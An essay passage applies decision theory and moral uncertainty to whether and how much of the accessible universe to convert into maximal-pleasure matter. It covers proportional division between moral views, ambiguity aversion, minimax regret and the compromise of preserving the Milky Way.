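*Beyond Existential Risk* reviews the evidence on whether the best possible experiences are really a thousand times better than others. In one preliminary survey, more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next. In senses such as hearing, by contrast, sensation seems to grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus. One could also imagine choosing between ten years as good as the best moments of one's life and a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience, with ten neutral years otherwise. Most people would probably not take the gamble, which suggests that they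 don't believe in a thousandfold difference. But evolution did not design people for well-being, so engineered minds might have experiences far better than people can imagine. The essay recommends agnosticism, which does not justify the enthusiast's 0.001.

Leaving matter idle could be the best choice if returns diminished for pleasure but not for suffering. According to the essay, a wonderful society ten times as large seems far less than ten times as good, but a hell ten times as large is fairly plausibly ten times as bad. Suppose that X galaxies of pleasure are worth √X, X galaxies of suffering are worth −0.5X, and a wrong theory means suffering. If the matter has no other use, the owner's expected value is 0.6√X − 0.2X, which is highest at X = 2.25. So she should convert about two galaxies and leave the other 20 billion idle for ever.

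However, this reasoning also applies to human survival. If there is a low limit to how good things can get but no limit to how bad they can get, a tiny chance that somebody fills the accessible universe with suffering outweighs all the good that people could do, and promoting human extinction might be one of the best things to do. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has a reason to doubt the view of value behind it.

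### Dividing the stock between moral views

In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd imagines a donor with 60 per cent credence in a moral view that favours global health charities and 40 per cent in one that favours future generations. Splitting her money 60/40 seems reasonable. But suppose each view implies that a dollar does five times as much good at the charity it favours as at the other. If she gives h per cent to global health, the expected value of her donations is 260 + 0.8h, so she maximizes expected value by giving everything to global health.

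To justify the 60/40 split, Lloyd imagines each moral view as a person who owns a share of the donor's resources equal to the donor's credence in that view. These owners can spend their shares as they like or trade with one another.

The owner of the stock should convert 85 per cent of it, not 60 per cent. Lloyd defends proportional division for moral doubt, but suspects that it is a bias when the doubt is about facts. Investors, for example, often spread their savings evenly over whatever funds a provider offers, so they put four fifths into bonds if it offers four bond funds and one stock fund. The only moral part of the owner's 0.6 is her credence of 0.85 that pleasure is what matters, so hedonism should determine the use of 85 per cent of the stock. Given her factual doubts, hedonism values conversion at 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the alternative use at 0.3, so that whole share should be converted.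 The other 15 per cent would go to ordinary lives.

An illusionist about consciousness could treat more of the doubt as doubt about what to value, and so convert closer to 60 per cent of the matter.

Proportional division avoids some of the difficulties of comparing moral theories. It needs no common unit for hedonism and its rivals, and a view's share does not grow with the stakes it assigns. If the owner has a credence of 0.001 in a view on which conversion is a terrible desecration, that view's share is 20 million galaxies, with no veto over the rest. The owner could still trade some of that share for a promise to leave a particular place alone.

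If the owner cannot divide the stock, Lloyd's theory calls for a lottery in which each view's chance of winning equals her credence in it. She would then have an 85 per cent chance of launching a wave of conversion that nobody could call back.

In the running example, dividing the stock 85/15 lowers expected value from 0.6 to 0.555. The justification is fairness between views, but moral views are not people, and nobody is wronged if one of them gets nothing. It is also unclear what fairness requires. In a rival theory by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, the views bargain, and if they fail to agree, a lottery gives one of them everything. A view with diminishing returns is more averse to the lottery, so it accepts a smaller share. If the view that favours ordinary lives has square-root returns, it gets about 4 per cent of the stock instead of 15. Lloyd sees no reason why a view's attitude to risk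 should reduce its share.

The stock may end up divided whatever the owner thinks is fair. *Beyond Existential Risk* raises the possibility that groups with different values will split space into territories, roughly in proportion to their power when settlement begins. This would not change what she should do with her own part under proportional value, but it could change it completely under square-root value. If she held a tenth of the stock and her neighbours were converting all of theirs, she should put her whole tenth to the alternative use, because 23 per cent of the whole stock should go to that use as a hedge and nobody else is providing any. If her neighbours all chose ordinary lives, she should convert everything she had.

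### Choosing without trustworthy probabilities

If no evidence about the slab will ever arrive, the owner may doubt that her probability of 0.6 means anything. In an experiment associated with Daniel Ellsberg, people can bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, or from one with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most choose the first urn. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion. In a common model of it, the decision-maker has a range of probabilities and judges each option by the probability that makes it look worst.

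Economists have reached opposite conclusions about whether ambiguity makes people wait longer. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, Miao and Wang (2004) describe an investor who can pay 145 for a project worth 100 today. The project's value may rise or fall by half in each of two later periods, and she values a payoff one period away at a fifth of its size. After one rise the project is worth 150, so she can invest and gain 5, or wait for a second rise that would make the gain 80. If she is sure that rises and falls are equally likely, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 80 = 8, so she waits. If she thinks the chance of a rise could be as low as a quarter and judges by that worst case, waiting is worth 4, so she invests.

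In *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, Nishimura and Ozaki (2002) get the opposite result for a firm deciding when to build a factory. As an invented example with no interest, suppose the factory costs 100 and earns 60 this year, then 150 next year in a boom or 20 in a slump. If p is the chance of a boom, building now is worth 130p − 20, and waiting to build only in a boom is worth 50p. At p = 0.5, building now is worth 45 and waiting is worth 25, so the firm should build now. If p could be as low as 0.2, building now is worth 6 in the worst case and waiting is worth 10, so an ambiguity-averse firm waits.

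The two cases differ in what happens after the decision-maker acts. The investor pays 145 for something worth 150 and faces no further uncertainty, so pessimism reduces only the value of waiting. The firm that builds still faces an uncertain market, whereas waiting lets it avoid a slump, so pessimism reduces the value of building more than the value of waiting. Miao and Wang show that a single model can produce both results, depending on whether the doubt is mainly about acting or about waiting. Executives' behaviour fits the investor's case, since an executive who exercises a stock option can sell the shares at a known price. Izhakian and Yermack (2017), in *Risk, ambiguity, and the exercise of employee stock options*, found that executives hold their options longer when share prices are more volatile, but tend to exercise them earlier when ambiguity is greater.

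Conversion is like building the factory, except that the doubt never ends. Suppose news were coming, and the owner's credence in the favoured theory ranged from 0.4 to 0.8. At worst, converting now would be worth 0.4 and holding until she learned the truth would be worth 0.58β, so she should hold if β was above about 0.69, rather than 0.833. However, ambiguity about whether an answer will ever come favours converting. If the yearly chance of an answer might be zero, she should judge the wait as if it were zero and convert at once.

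If she will learn nothing more, ambiguity aversion gives her no reason to hold matter. If her credence ranges from 0.4 to 0.8, conversion is worth at least 0.4, which is still better than using the matter for ordinary lives. If it ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, conversion could be worth as little as 0.2, and she should use the matter for ordinary lives today.

She could also choose without probabilities. The *maximin* rule picks the option with the best worst case, which is the alternative use, worth 0.3 whether or not the theory is right. *Minimax regret* picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best choice given the facts. If she converts a share x, her regret is 0.7(1 − x) if the theory is right and 0.3x if it is wrong. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at x = 0.7, so she converts 70 per cent.

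| Rule, with no news expected | Share converted if the alternative is worth 0.3 | Share converted if it is worth 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, proportional to resources | 100% | 100% |
| Expected value, square root | 77% | 99.96% |
| Proportional division of moral doubt | 85% | 85% |
| Worst credence between 0.2 and 0.8 | 0% | 100% |
| Minimax regret | 70% | 99.9% |
| Maximin | 0% | 0% |

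Whatever she doesn't convert goes to ordinary lives, so no rule in the table leaves matter idle. Maximin converts nothing even when ordinary lives are almost worthless, which is a good reason to reject it here.

Minimax regret depends heavily on which possibilities the owner includes. If she adds the possibility that the slab would suffer, worth −0.5, her regret in that case is 0.8x and she converts only 47 per cent. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, argue that classical decision theory is too rigid in treating each state of the world as either possible or impossible. They give each state a "degree of membership" between 0 and 1, and the degrees need not sum to 1. If the suffering state has a degree of one half and the others have 1, she converts 64 per cent. Below three eighths, the suffering state no longer affects her choice.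 But a degree of one half is as hard to justify as the credence she gave up.

She might instead conclude that neither option is better and that they are not exactly equal. Philosophers call such preferences incomplete. If her credence ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, conversion is better at some values in the range and ordinary lives are better at others, and she may have no reason to base her choice on any one value. Both choices are then permissible. That doesn't make it permissible to leave the stock idle while she decides, because whatever she eventually does with it would be worth more if she did it today, at every credence in the range.

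### Leaving some of it alone

All of this assumes that untouched matter is worthless. Some environmental philosophers disagree, and hold that natural processes have value even where nothing is alive, because they created everything that exists. If they are right, the whole cosmos may deserve the protection that people give to wilderness. In the running example, leaving a galaxy untouched is better than converting it only if the untouched galaxy is worth more than 0.6 of a galaxy of successful hedonium. Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, doubt that preservation is worth so much across most of the cosmos. They find it almost unthinkable that turning the Earth into a dead planet could be good, and they take this as evidence that it would be good to turn dead planets into something better.

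Baum and Owe, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, propose that people preserve Earth and its surroundings for existing life and optimize everything else for some conception of value. They also suggest preserving any other places that turn out to have life or special moral significance. They leave open where the boundary should be and what to optimize for. They say Bostrom favours a similar plan, in which almost all the accessible universe becomes hedonium and the Milky Way remains for humans and other life from Earth.

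Under the compromise, an enthusiast for conversion would give up only one galaxy, the Milky Way, which is no more than cosmic expansion puts out of reach in four months. The compromise might also prevent a war over what to do with the cosmos.

Pearce's version spares only a "negligible island (or archipelago)" of minds. He imagines richly happy minds rather than people as they are now. Their happiness would still rise and fall with events, because he thinks uniform bliss is incompatible with intelligence or critical insight. He calls the compromise theoretically inelegant, and a strict utilitarian has to agree, since converting the island too would produce slightly more pleasure. Baum and Owe have some sympathy with the utilitarian objection and say they cannot definitively reject it.

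Baum and Owe also present their plan as a hedge. If the optimization fails, perhaps because an AI told to maximize happiness fills space with smiley faces, Earth will still be there. How well this hedge works depends on how value grows with resources. If a hundred billion flourishing people come close to the best possible future, one preserved galaxy secures nearly everything that matters. If value is proportional to resources, it secures almost nothing, because the owner still has a 0.4 chance of wasting the other 20 billion galaxies. If value grows with the square root of resources, she needs to put 23 per cent of the stock, more than 4 billion galaxies, into ordinary lives. The hedge also fails if whatever destroys the value elsewhere spreads to the preserved region, as Baum and Owe acknowledge.

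Baum and Owe consider what people should do if even a long inquiry produces no definitive answer. One response would be to leave the cosmos alone, on the grounds that altering it without knowing how would be reckless or arrogant. Baum and Owe are sceptical, because people have to make almost every important decision under some uncertainty.
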